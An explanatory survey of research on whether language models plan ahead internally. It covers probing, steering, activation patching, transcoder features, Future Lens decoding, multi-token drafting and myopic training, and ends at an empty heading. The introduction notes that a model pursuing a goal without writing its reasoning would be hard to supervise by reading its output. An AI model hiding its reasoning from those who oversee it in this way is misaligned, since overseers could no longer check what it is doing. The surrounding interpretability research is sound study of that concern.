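# Evidence that language models plan ahead for tokens they will later generate

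## What would it mean for a language model to plan ahead?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it fixes each token before starting on the next. This procedure doesn't require a model to choose a later word early, though some sentences seem to need it. A line in a rhyming poem has to end with a word that rhymes, and a writer of English has to choose "a" or "an" before writing the noun that determines which is correct.

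Research on planning in language models examines whether a model's internal state, partway through a text, already carries information about later tokens, and whether that information affects what the model writes in between. This matters in practice because a model that could work toward a goal without writing down any of its reasoning would be hard to supervise by reading its output. That is one reason Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set out to measure the ability in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Researchers have used the word "planning" loosely, for findings of very different strength, and telling those findings apart takes some knowledge of how the models work and what the research tools can detect.

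### How a transformer writes

The models in this research are transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens. Common words are often single tokens, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and its place in the sequence is called its position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, which add to it through two mechanisms. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, reworks the information already present at the position. Researchers call the vector at one position after one layer a hidden state, and the running sum of the layers' additions the residual stream.

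Attention lets the state at each position draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The program that runs the model then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again. Each run, called a forward pass, yields one new token.

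Later passes do not start from nothing. For every position and every layer, the model stores two vectors that it computed from the hidden state there, a key and a value. When a new token comes in, attention compares the new position with the stored keys, and the result sets how much of each stored value to take in. This store is the key-value cache. Its purpose is speed: by the account in *Beyond Speedup* (2026), it reduces the work in each step from an amount that grows with the square of the text's length to one that grows in proportion to the length. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) gives the procedure in compact form:

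$$(h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad p(x_{t+1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(f_{\mathrm{head}}(o_t))$$

Here $x_t$ is the incoming token, $h_t$ is the cache after the model has processed that token, and $o_t$ is the final hidden state at that position, which the model uses to compute the probabilities of the next token.

### What can pass from one step to a later one

Under the formula, information about a later word can reach the step that writes it only through the text or the cache. A model uses the text when it writes an outline and then follows it. The cache stores hidden states that later positions read through attention. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call planning explicit when the plan is part of the output and implicit when it is in the hidden states. The final state $o_t$ only helps pick one token and does not enter the cache, so an implicit plan that lasts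 beyond that step has to form in the layers below.

The model computes every entry in the cache from the text by fixed rules, so it could rebuild the cache if someone deleted it. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes the general point that the hidden states of a deterministic model contain no knowledge that was absent from its input. Models can differ in how and when they organise that information. One model might work out a suitable rhyme at the start of a line and store it, while another might work it out from the same text just before writing it, and the two could write the same line. Where the program draws tokens at random, an early state can make a later word likely but cannot fix it, because draws that have not happened yet will also affect the word.

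*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) estimates the longest chain of computation a network can perform without producing anything readable. In an ordinary transformer, the chain is no longer than the forward pass for one token, but some other designs allow longer chains. A looped transformer, which repeats its forward pass several times between tokens, multiplies that length by the number of repeats, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Mamba models and DeltaNet models such as Kimi-K3 usually carry an internal state from token to token, but an equivalent calculation can be done in parallel, so their chains are only moderately longer than a transformer's.

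### The research tools

A **probe** is a small model trained to read one piece of information from another model's hidden states. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses a simple probe that multiplies a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and converts the result into probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$, for the token that the model will write some distance ahead. If the probe does well on texts it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain information about that token. Probing was popular between 2016 and 2019, and it showed that network activations contain many kinds of information (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). But finding information in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built versions of a training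 task in which a given linguistic property could not help the model, and probes still recovered the property.

A probe's accuracy can also come from clues unrelated to foresight. Sion trained probes to identify a route that a model had not taken through a small symbolic world, but a probe that could detect the chosen option could get the unchosen one by elimination. After Sion removed this shortcut, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, a gap that chance could easily produce. This result shows only that this probe did not find the information in these cases, not that the model lacked it. The logit lens, a quicker method that needs no training, applies the model's own final scoring step to a hidden state from a middle layer. Its positive and negative results can both mislead too, since later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information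 that the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

**Steering** adds a chosen vector to a hidden state and records how the output changes. Maar and colleagues use it to turn a poem away from words that rhyme with "sick" and toward words that rhyme with "pain". They average the hidden state at the end of many first lines for each rhyme, subtract the "sick" average from the "pain" average, multiply the difference by 1.5, and add the result at a single position. If the next line then ends on the new rhyme, the change at the early position caused it. This is good evidence of what a hidden state can do, but weaker evidence of what it does without intervention, because adding a large vector may create a state that never arises in ordinary writing.

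The position at which steering is applied also matters a great deal. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, steered small open models toward a different rhyme word and found that the effective position was almost always the last one before that word. A vector added there can raise the word's score directly, without any plan. Steering with randomly chosen features also had its greatest effect at that position, but the effect was far smaller.

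**Activation patching** replaces a hidden state with one from another real run of the model. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". A researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one hidden state swapped for its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now writes "Paris", the swapped state was sufficient to produce that answer in that setting. If it still writes "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. Patching is less artificial than steering because the new state comes from a real run. But it replaces the entire vector at once, so a success does not show which of the many things in the vector changed the answer.

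**Transcoder features** are more specific. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for one recognisable concept, such as the word "accountant" or the sound "-ayed". To find features, researchers train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that takes the input $\mathbf{h}$ of an MLP and learns to reproduce the MLP's output by way of a much longer vector $\mathbf{z}$ in which nearly every entry is zero:

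$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is one feature. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use for Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label each feature from the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely, then trace which features feed into which others. A cross-layer transcoder does the same job as a per-layer transcoder, but for several layers together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained one with 30 million features to study Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

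The resulting diagrams describe the auxiliary network, which only approximates the model. Because attention patterns are held fixed, the diagrams miss any feature that works by changing where attention goes. They would also miss a plan that the transcoder has no feature for, and they include error terms that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat each diagram as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or boosting the features in the real model.

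### Forward planning, backward planning and improvisation

Hanna and Ameisen complain that most earlier studies searched models for signs of a goal and called this planning, without checking whether the model reasoned toward the goal. Their definition requires both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a model given $n$ tokens of input has an internal representation of some token or concept $t$ that causes it to write $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k>1$, so that at least one other token comes first. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that "licenses" $t$, meaning earlier words that make $t$ a fitting thing to write when the model gets there.

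Maar and colleagues use the same two terms but define them differently. They define forward planning as creating an early representation that encodes properties of a later token, and backward planning as using that representation to generate the tokens in between. They add causal requirements for *successful* planning, where the representation must influence whether the goal token appears and the tokens in between must make that token more likely. Suppose a model has a readable representation of the coming rhyme at the end of a line but never uses it. The model has planned forward, though unsuccessfully, under Maar and colleagues' definition, but it has not planned forward under Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen's causal definition is more useful because the term look-ahead already covers the mere ability to decode later tokens from an earlier hidden state.

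"Licensing" is hard to measure, but Maar and colleagues have a clever test for it. They take the second line of a couplet that a model has written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and remove its last word. They also remove the first line, so that nothing in the prompt calls for a rhyme, and have the model finish the second line again. If the earlier words in the line led toward the rhyme, the model should produce words ending in "-ick" more often than it would by chance.

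The alternative to planning is improvisation. An improvising model writes a line without regard for how it will end, and only at the last position does it choose a word that both makes sense and rhymes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude's developers expected it to improvise in a rhyming couplet but found that it planned. Improvisation can also produce a proper rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports no trace of a plan when Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, finished the same couplet with one.

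That analysis defines the contrast formally. A feature counts as planning for a later token if the token is among those the feature most strongly promotes, and if subtracting the feature at an early position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. A feature counts as improvisation if it promotes the token but has an effect only at the position just before that token.

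In one example from Nainani and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B was writing a Python command to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which requires an index "1" near the end. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and did not write the "1".

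They exclude cases as undecidable if the later token was already in the prompt or the intervention produced nonsense. Even with these exclusions, their criterion only tests whether the words in between changed, and suppressing almost anything important will change a sentence. It does not show that the original words were suited to the planned one, which the regeneration test checks.

None of these definitions requires searching through options or proving that a plan reaches its goal. Some sceptics hold that a system that takes constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning, and Maar and colleagues accept that this argument naturally extends to implicit planning. They mean something more modest by planning, closer to how human speakers prepare a few words ahead.

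### Two cases that look like planning

Hanna and Ameisen illustrate their definition with a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe trained on the model's hidden states could probably predict tokens far ahead, because the state at "4" encodes the number four and the probe can learn the arithmetic that gives the later 8 and 10. The model doesn't need to represent those later numbers in advance, since at each step it can read the last number and add two. If it did hold an early representation of "10" and a researcher deleted it, the model could still write "10" after reaching "8". A model that always outputs the same token is a more extreme case, since all its later tokens can be predicted even though there is nothing to plan.

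The other example could meet the condition for forward planning. Given the prompt "The capital of Texas", a model continues with "is" and then "Austin". The model may already have a representation of Austin at the position of "Texas", before it has written "is". If a researcher removes this representation and the model no longer writes "Austin", then the representation caused a word two positions later, and the condition holds. Backward planning would require that the Austin representation also help to produce "is". That is unlikely, since a reader can predict "is" without knowing the capital of Texas.

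It is unclear why a model would prepare an answer before the answer is useful. One proposal is that training rewards this preparation, which is called pre-caching. The Texas sentence also points to a better test, using a sentence in which an earlier word depends on a later one. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" depends on the noun, so a representation of "accountant" is useful before the model generates that word.

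### A scale of evidence

These cases suggest a three-level scale, and much of the disagreement in this field is about which level a given result reaches.

At the lowest level, a later token is *decodable* from an earlier hidden state. The number sequence meets this standard. The strength of a decoding result depends on what it is compared with. A probe that merely beats random guessing may have picked up only what an attentive reader would expect next, so *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also compares its probe with predictors that receive only the text written so far. Ma and Rui call a representation "planning-compatible" only if the later word is much easier to decode at one position than at others. They chose the term to leave open whether the model uses the representation.

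At the next level up, the earlier state *causes* the later word. Researchers test this by intervening at a position well before the word, through patching, steering or suppressing features. Ma and Rui call a position that passes this test a causally active planning site. The causal test is much harder to pass than decoding. In most of the models they patched, Ma and Rui found that swapping the state at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme, even in large models where a probe could read the rhyme from that state. The Austin representation would belong at this level.

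At the highest level, the representation also *shapes the words between*. To test this, a researcher changes the represented word and checks whether the intermediate tokens now suit the new one. Maar and colleagues give an example from Gemma2 9B. After a first line ending in "wing", the model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering changed both the final word and the phrase leading up to it. Only evidence of this kind meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

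A model that fails to meet one level can still meet the levels below it, so it may plan forward without planning backward. Even meeting the highest level is little evidence of how the representation arose. As Sion points out, a system can have a prediction available because it stored one earlier, without working through the possibilities at the time. A model whose early representation of "rabbit" governs a whole line of verse might have compared several endings, or it might equally have relied only on a learned association between "carrot" and "rabbit".

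## Can later words be read from a model's state before it writes them?

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much a single hidden state reveals about tokens beyond the next one. They tried to recover up to four upcoming tokens from one state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. This is hard because GPT-J normally draws on the states at all earlier positions when it writes, whereas a decoder in this experiment starts from one vector, without the preceding text.

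Their running example is "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". The state at "in" has to lead to "New", because GPT-J predicts its next token from that state. It doesn't have to contain anything about "York", which GPT-J can compute one position later, when "New" is part of its input.

### Four ways to decode one state

The simplest decoders are linear maps, which are probes of the kind described earlier. Write $\mathbf{h}^{l}_{T}$ for the state at position $T$ after layer $l$. One map, $g$, goes straight from this state to a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. Another map, $f$, estimates a later hidden state. GPT-J chooses the token $k$ places ahead from its final-layer state at position $T+k-1$, so the map aims for

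$$f(\mathbf{h}^{l}_{T}) \approx \mathbf{h}^{28}_{T+k-1}$$

and GPT-J's own scoring step then turns the estimate into a token. Pal and colleagues trained separate maps for every layer and every distance. Their training data came from 100,000 positions in the Pile, the text collection that GPT-J itself had learned from.

The fixed-prompt method is a form of activation patching. The researchers run the Madison Square Garden sentence and save the state at "in" after some layer. They then run an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about", replace the state at its last word after the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If GPT-J writes "New York City", which nothing in the new prompt suggests, the information must have come from the saved state.

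A transplant might fail only because the prompt was bad at drawing the information out. So the last method replaces the prompt's words with ten trained vectors, using a separate set for each layer, while GPT-J stays frozen. Training adjusts the vectors to bring the output closer to the original run's probabilities for the token two places ahead. Prompts trained for that distance also worked well at the other distances.

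The table gives the accuracy of each method at its best layer, in per cent, on 1,000 test positions.

| Method | Next token | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to a later hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

A baseline built only from counts of adjacent token pairs in 900,000 documents reached 20.1% at two tokens ahead. Both linear maps did modestly better, the learned prompt more than doubled that figure, and the fixed prompts barely matched it.

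In the two prompt rows, accuracy partly rises with distance, though it would be expected to fall. This happens because the prompt methods, as the study's equations show, also give GPT-J the true tokens in between. When it predicts the token four ahead, it has both the transplanted state and three tokens of the actual continuation, so those scores are weak evidence of what the state alone contains. The linear maps don't receive the tokens in between, and their accuracy roughly halves between two and four tokens ahead. Even the 48.4% depends on one supplied token. A stricter baseline would train the same kind of prompt and supply the same token without the transplanted state, but the only comparison outside the four methods is with the pair counts.

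### What counts as a correct answer

Pal and colleagues counted a decoder's prediction as correct if it matched the token that GPT-J itself ranked first at that point, even if the original document had a different one. A perfect decoder could in principle score 100% on this measure, because a model that always picks its top-ranked token has only one possible continuation for a given text. A decoder scored against the original document could not expect to reach 100%, because a human author's next words are uncertain even given all the preceding text. Only a score against the model's own continuation can help show whether a state contains information about what the model will write, which matters for the later question of self-prediction.

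The choice of test positions made the task easier. The researchers kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the document's next token correctly, and these are likely to be more predictable than average. The 48.4% therefore doesn't measure performance at randomly chosen positions.

### Why some tokens are easier to decode

The clearest influence on accuracy is the model's confidence. When Pal and colleagues grouped the two-ahead predictions by model confidence, the learned prompt was right 26% of the time in the lowest group (under 30% confidence) and 95% of the time in the highest (over 90%). We would expect this if a state can encode several tokens at once mainly where the text leaves little choice.

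Set phrases are an obvious case. The researchers gave GPT-J the words "Marty McFly from" and decoded every layer's state at "from". The early layers gave places, such as Australia, which often follow "from". Film-related words appeared from about layer 6, and layer 25 gave "Back to the Future". It is hard to tell whether the state represents four coming words or one film, whose title GPT-J has presumably seen many times. The researchers describe their work as extending research on memorised phrases.

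Names should then be easier to decode than other text, but they weren't. The learned prompt's accuracy on names of several tokens was 44% at two tokens ahead, 42% at three and 37% at four, about the same as its overall accuracy or somewhat lower. Accuracy varied more with the type of the last token read. It was about 52% when that token was a lowercase word with a space before it and 33% when it was a number, though only about 24 of the 1,000 test positions followed a number.

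Accuracy also depended on the layer. Next-token accuracy was highest at the last layer, while the learned prompt's two-ahead accuracy peaked at layer 14 of 28. The researchers conclude that the middle layers encode the later tokens. But part of this pattern comes from the method. Later positions can read a transplanted state only through attention in the layers above it, and there are none above layer 28. The prompt methods would therefore do badly near the top of the network, whatever the states there contained.

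How quickly the information fades also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information the computation over a whole prefix carries about the final hidden states at later positions. This amount fell to about a fifth of its starting value ten tokens ahead in models trained on sequences from a formal grammar, but stayed comparatively high in models trained to find paths through a graph, where an early step can depend on the destination.

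### Ordinary text at longer distances

GPT-J dates from 2021, and the Future Lens tests stop at four tokens. Ma and Rui went further with three much larger models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. They had each model continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, using its top-ranked token at every step, and trained linear probes at each layer to predict the model's token $k$ places ahead. Like Pal and colleagues, they scored the probes against the model's own continuation. Their baseline was a unigram model, which uses only how common each token is in the continuations.

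Probe accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, it was indistinguishable from the unigram baseline at every layer of all three models. The result held whether the correct token had to be the probe's first choice or just in its top five. So on ordinary prose, a linear probe on one state seems to predict only a few tokens ahead.

Ma and Rui ran this test as a control for their work on rhyme, where the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break and the same kind of probe does far better. The control shows that a probe cannot read a word that far ahead from just any hidden state.

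The result is weaker evidence that states contain nothing about distant tokens. A linear probe for Gemma-3-27B has about 1.4 billion weights, and the researchers trained each one on continuations of only 1,000 passages, so it could easily have missed a faint signal. The result is also an average over all positions, so a few places where a distant token was already settled, such as the end of a familiar quotation, would hardly change it.

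### Does the probe read the prediction or make it?

If a probe correctly outputs "York" from the state at "in", the state may already represent "York". It may also represent only "the location of Madison Square Garden", with the probe having learned from its training examples that "York" tends to come two tokens after states like this. In that case, the probe predicted "York" before GPT-J did.

The usual defence is to keep the probe simple. Hewitt and Liang raised the concern in 2019 that a probe could compute its target from weak features, and *How Much is Left?* (2026) argues that its single linear layer can't do this. Such a probe can't perform elaborate computation, but it may still learn simple associations. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that a linear map applied directly to a model's input embeddings, the vectors for tokens before any layer has processed them, can often reproduce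 next-token predictions based on pair frequencies. For GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, the correlation with the true pair statistics was above 0.90. Since no layer had run yet, the map itself supplied the predictions.

The learned prompt has about 41,000 trained parameters, against nearly 17 million in a linear map between hidden states, so it has much less room to memorise associations. But the language model does further computation on the state it receives. After a transplant at layer 14, half of GPT-J's layers have yet to run, and they can compute "York" from the saved state and the word "New" much as they would in the original sentence. A high score therefore shows that the state is a good starting point for computing the later token, but not that the state already contains it.

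Baselines help with this objection because they show how well simpler information predicts later words. Pair counts and word frequencies are weak baselines, and the text-only predictors of Jung and colleagues are much stronger. Applying the same kind of map to the input embeddings would show how well the probe can predict later words before the model has done any computation. Ma and Rui's comparison between positions also helps, since general predictability would make a word easier to decode at positions nearer to it.

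### Does the model use what the probe finds?

None of these baselines shows that the model uses the information. Ma and Rui point out that attention may gather information at a position without any later computation reading it from there. The final layer is an extreme example because its states never enter the cache. If a probe reads the token five places ahead from one of these states, the model can't be using that copy to write the token, though it may use another copy in a lower layer.

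Only an intervention can show whether the model uses this information, and it has to be made in the text where the model would ordinarily use it. The Future Lens transplants are interventions, but they put the state into a different prompt, often one trained to draw information out of it. They show what GPT-J can do with the state there, but not what it does with it in the original sentence. Interventions also need controls, because damaging a state may change the output for reasons unrelated to the information it holds. As controls in their rhyme experiments, Ma and Rui swapped in a vector of zeros and a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. With either one, the model produced the target rhyme at a very low rate at most, so the effect of a real patch came from what the patched state contained.

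### Newer models and multi-token drafting

Later researchers have mostly used Future Lens to study other questions. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) applied it to small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to see whether the noun is already decodable when a model chooses "a" or "an". *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) trained similar linear maps on Gemma 2 to investigate why look-ahead arises.

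Training can make later tokens easier to decode. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters either on next-token prediction alone or with an added task of predicting something about several later tokens. It then probed the final layer for tokens up to 20 places ahead, scoring the probes against real web text. Later tokens were generally easier to decode from the models with the added task, but these models were often worse at predicting the next token. One variant had the clearest signal two to five tokens ahead, but a weaker signal than the ordinary model from twelve tokens onward. A model of this size can therefore hold more information about later tokens than it learns to hold in ordinary training, but the extra information seems to compete with next-token prediction. The paper's own method, which trains a model to predict its own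 later hidden states, largely avoided this trade-off.

The most impressive figures come from work on speeding up text generation. Engineers have a model draft several tokens at once, then check the draft in a single ordinary pass and keep only the tokens the model would have written anyway. The speed-up therefore depends on how well the drafts match the model's own continuation.

In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) added meaningless placeholder tokens after the question "what is two plus two?". At the placeholders, an unmodified model ranked the correct later words of its answer among its top 200 candidates. Fine-tuning with special placeholder tokens moved the correct words into the top ten. With a small network added to make the drafted words fit together, Tulu3-8B drafted eight extra tokens per step and wrote code and mathematics nearly five times as fast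 as before, with no loss of quality. On general chat and knowledge questions, it was about two and a half times as fast.

Some of this ability needs no training. In *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026) left Llama 3 and Qwen3 models unchanged and used the average of the prompt's token embeddings as the placeholder. This cut the number of model runs by up to 42%. In the upper layers of a small Llama model, the placeholder's hidden state came to resemble the state the real next token would have had, and the resemblance was closer for drafts that passed the check. The model seems to fill in a rough version of the missing word and then predict from that.

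In these methods, each placeholder can attend to the whole text and passes through every layer, so the model does new computation there that it would not do in ordinary writing. Future Lens instead tries to read several tokens from one state. *Next Token or Vector?* (2026) describes a design closer to that, which drafts up to five further tokens from a single context representation that a frozen model produces at each step. But a successful draft, whether from placeholders or from a single representation, shows only that the text so far makes the next few tokens predictable to a network set up to predict them. The model may still work out each token only when it reaches that position.

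## Does training make a model prepare for later words, or is the preparation a by-product?

Pal and colleagues' Future Lens experiments showed that a probe can often read the next few tokens from a hidden state, but not how that information got there. Training scores a language model only on the next token at each position, so it isn't obvious why a state should contain anything about the tokens after that. The information may be a by-product, because whatever helps to predict the next token may also help to predict later ones. Or training may reward a model for doing some of the work for later tokens early.

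In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named these two explanations and devised a training method that rules one of them out. The answer depends on the task and on easily missed details of the method.

### How the loss at one word changes an earlier computation

During training, a transformer processes a whole passage at once. At each position it assigns a probability to the actual next token, and the loss at that position is the negative logarithm of that probability. The training program then calculates the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the total loss, and uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls.

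In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model must predict "is" at "Texas", and the loss at that position depends only on that prediction. At "is" it must predict "Austin", and attention at that position draws on the state at "Texas". The prediction of "Austin" would be better if the computation at "Texas" had already retrieved the name of the capital. So the gradient of the loss at "is" flows back through attention and changes how the model computes the state at "Texas".

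To write this down, Wu and colleagues pretend that each position has its own copy of the weights. With $\theta_i$ for the copy at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

A real transformer uses one set of weights everywhere, so training adds up all these terms and applies the sum to that set. For a passage of three tokens, the terms are

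$$\begin{pmatrix}\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1 & \nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2 & \nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3\\ 0 & \nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2 & \nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3\\ 0 & 0 & \nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3\end{pmatrix}$$

The terms on the diagonal improve each position's prediction of its own next token. The terms above the diagonal change an earlier computation to improve a later prediction, and these are the terms that can reward preparation. The terms below the diagonal are all zero because a later computation cannot affect an earlier prediction.

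Wu and colleagues measured the diagonal and off-diagonal parts in saved training checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open model. The diagonal part was larger throughout, even though a passage of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and myopic training

**Pre-caching** means computing something at one position that is useless for predicting the next token but useful for later ones. The rival explanation, **breadcrumbs**, is that the features most useful for predicting the next token happen to be the ones later positions need too. Pre-caching requires only that the off-diagonal gradient terms, which link the loss at later positions to computation at earlier ones, have shaped the weights. It doesn't require the model to have intentions.

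**Myopic training** removes those terms. The model still reads its past through attention, exactly as an ordinary model does, but the training program cuts the gradient where it would pass back into an earlier position's hidden state. Nothing an earlier position computes can then earn credit for a later success. Formally, weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

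The last argument represents the weights at the current position, and the others represent the weights at earlier positions. A myopic model's weights give the best possible performance at the current position when the weights at earlier positions are held fixed.

The **myopia gap** is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary model. If breadcrumbs fully explain the preparation, the gap should be close to zero. Researchers estimate it by training one model of each kind and subtracting their losses. Wu and colleagues proved that myopic training reaches a myopic solution, but the proof assumes a loss surface with a single lowest point, which real networks do not have. Part of a measured gap may therefore come from difficulty in training.

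### A task that rewards storing something early

The clearest evidence for pre-caching comes from an artificial task. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The answer is the current number when the switch is off, and a sum of sines of the ten previous numbers when it is on. The value $\sin(10x_n)$ never helps at position $n$, but it may help at any of the next ten.

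Suppose the two previous numbers were 0.1 and 0.2. A model that pre-caches computes $\sin(10\times 0.1)=0.841$ at the position of the first number and $\sin(10\times 0.2)=0.909$ at the position of the second, and stores both. The later position only has to add them, which gives 1.75. A model that stored only the raw numbers would have to fetch both and compute both sines in its remaining layers. Adding the numbers first would give the wrong answer, since $\sin(10\times 0.3)$ is 0.141. With ten past numbers and a two-layer network, doing all of this at the later position becomes very hard.

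Wu and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on 30 million sequences. The table gives the loss divided by $p$, which makes the rows comparable. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| $p$ | Normal training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 |

At $p=1$ the myopic model did no better than one that always outputs zero. Perhaps more surprisingly, the normal model still learned to compute the sines at $p=0.01$, where the switch is on so rarely that about 90% of the stored sines ($0.99^{10}\approx 0.904$) are never used.

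Probes confirmed that after the first layer, the normal model's state contained the sine of the current number but none of the earlier sines, and that after the second layer it contained the earlier ones too. The linear probes could not have calculated the sine from $x_n$ themselves, because the correlation between $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ is below $10^{-20}$.

So a transformer can learn to pre-cache from a loss that concerns only the current output. But a small network can hardly succeed at this task any other way, and that may not be true of ordinary text.

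### Multiplication

Multiplication lies in between. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. On four-digit numbers times eight-digit numbers, the normal model got the whole answer right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. Both were perfect on three digits by eight, and both nearly always failed on eight by eight. Preparation seems to matter most for problems near the limit of what the network can do.

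With eight digits first and four second, the normal model scored 51% and the myopic one 41%, a far smaller gap even though the problem is mathematically the same. Whatever the normal model prepared depended heavily on the order of the digits.

In a further test, the researchers limited both numbers to five digits and padded them with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros contain no information, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. With the longer padding, normal training did better and reached 99% accuracy on the hardest products, while accuracy under myopic training fell from 39% to 5% on the same products. A myopic model gains nothing by working on the product while it reads a zero, since the next token is another zero. The longer input probably also made the relevant digits harder for attention to find.

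### Web text

For English, Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 design from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a collection of web text. The normal model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40. This gap of 0.12 means the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average.

For comparison, a third model with the same design but no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Access to earlier positions therefore lowers the normal model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, without any reward for preparing. In web text, at this model size, most of the benefit of reading earlier positions comes from breadcrumbs.

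A small gap could still hide a good deal of preparation if preparing improved predictions at later positions about as much as it worsened the current one. To check for this, the researchers trained another model only to predict the next token, using past hidden states from the finished normal model. It scored 3.26, which was 0.02 better than the normal model. So any preparation for later tokens worsened the normal model's next-token predictions very little.

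The gap also changed over the course of the passage. The myopic model was slightly better at the start, where there is little earlier text to use, and fell behind as the earlier text grew longer. Results from 64-token passages may therefore understate how much pre-caching contributes in a long document.

To study larger models, Wu and colleagues used Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap in loss grew with size. They conclude that larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones cannot.

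That conclusion needs some care because the Pythia models had already been through normal training before they were trained on 10 million further passages, either normally or myopically. The gap therefore measures how much myopic training harms a model that may already pre-cache. The larger models also processed fewer passages per update, so they went through many more updates (about 156,000 for the largest against about 20,000 for the smallest), which left more opportunity for damage. The models with 70 and 160 million parameters shared the same settings, and the gap still grew between them, so the settings don't explain the whole trend. But these runs don't give a reliable estimate of how much the gap grows with model size.

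### Features that arrive through shared weights

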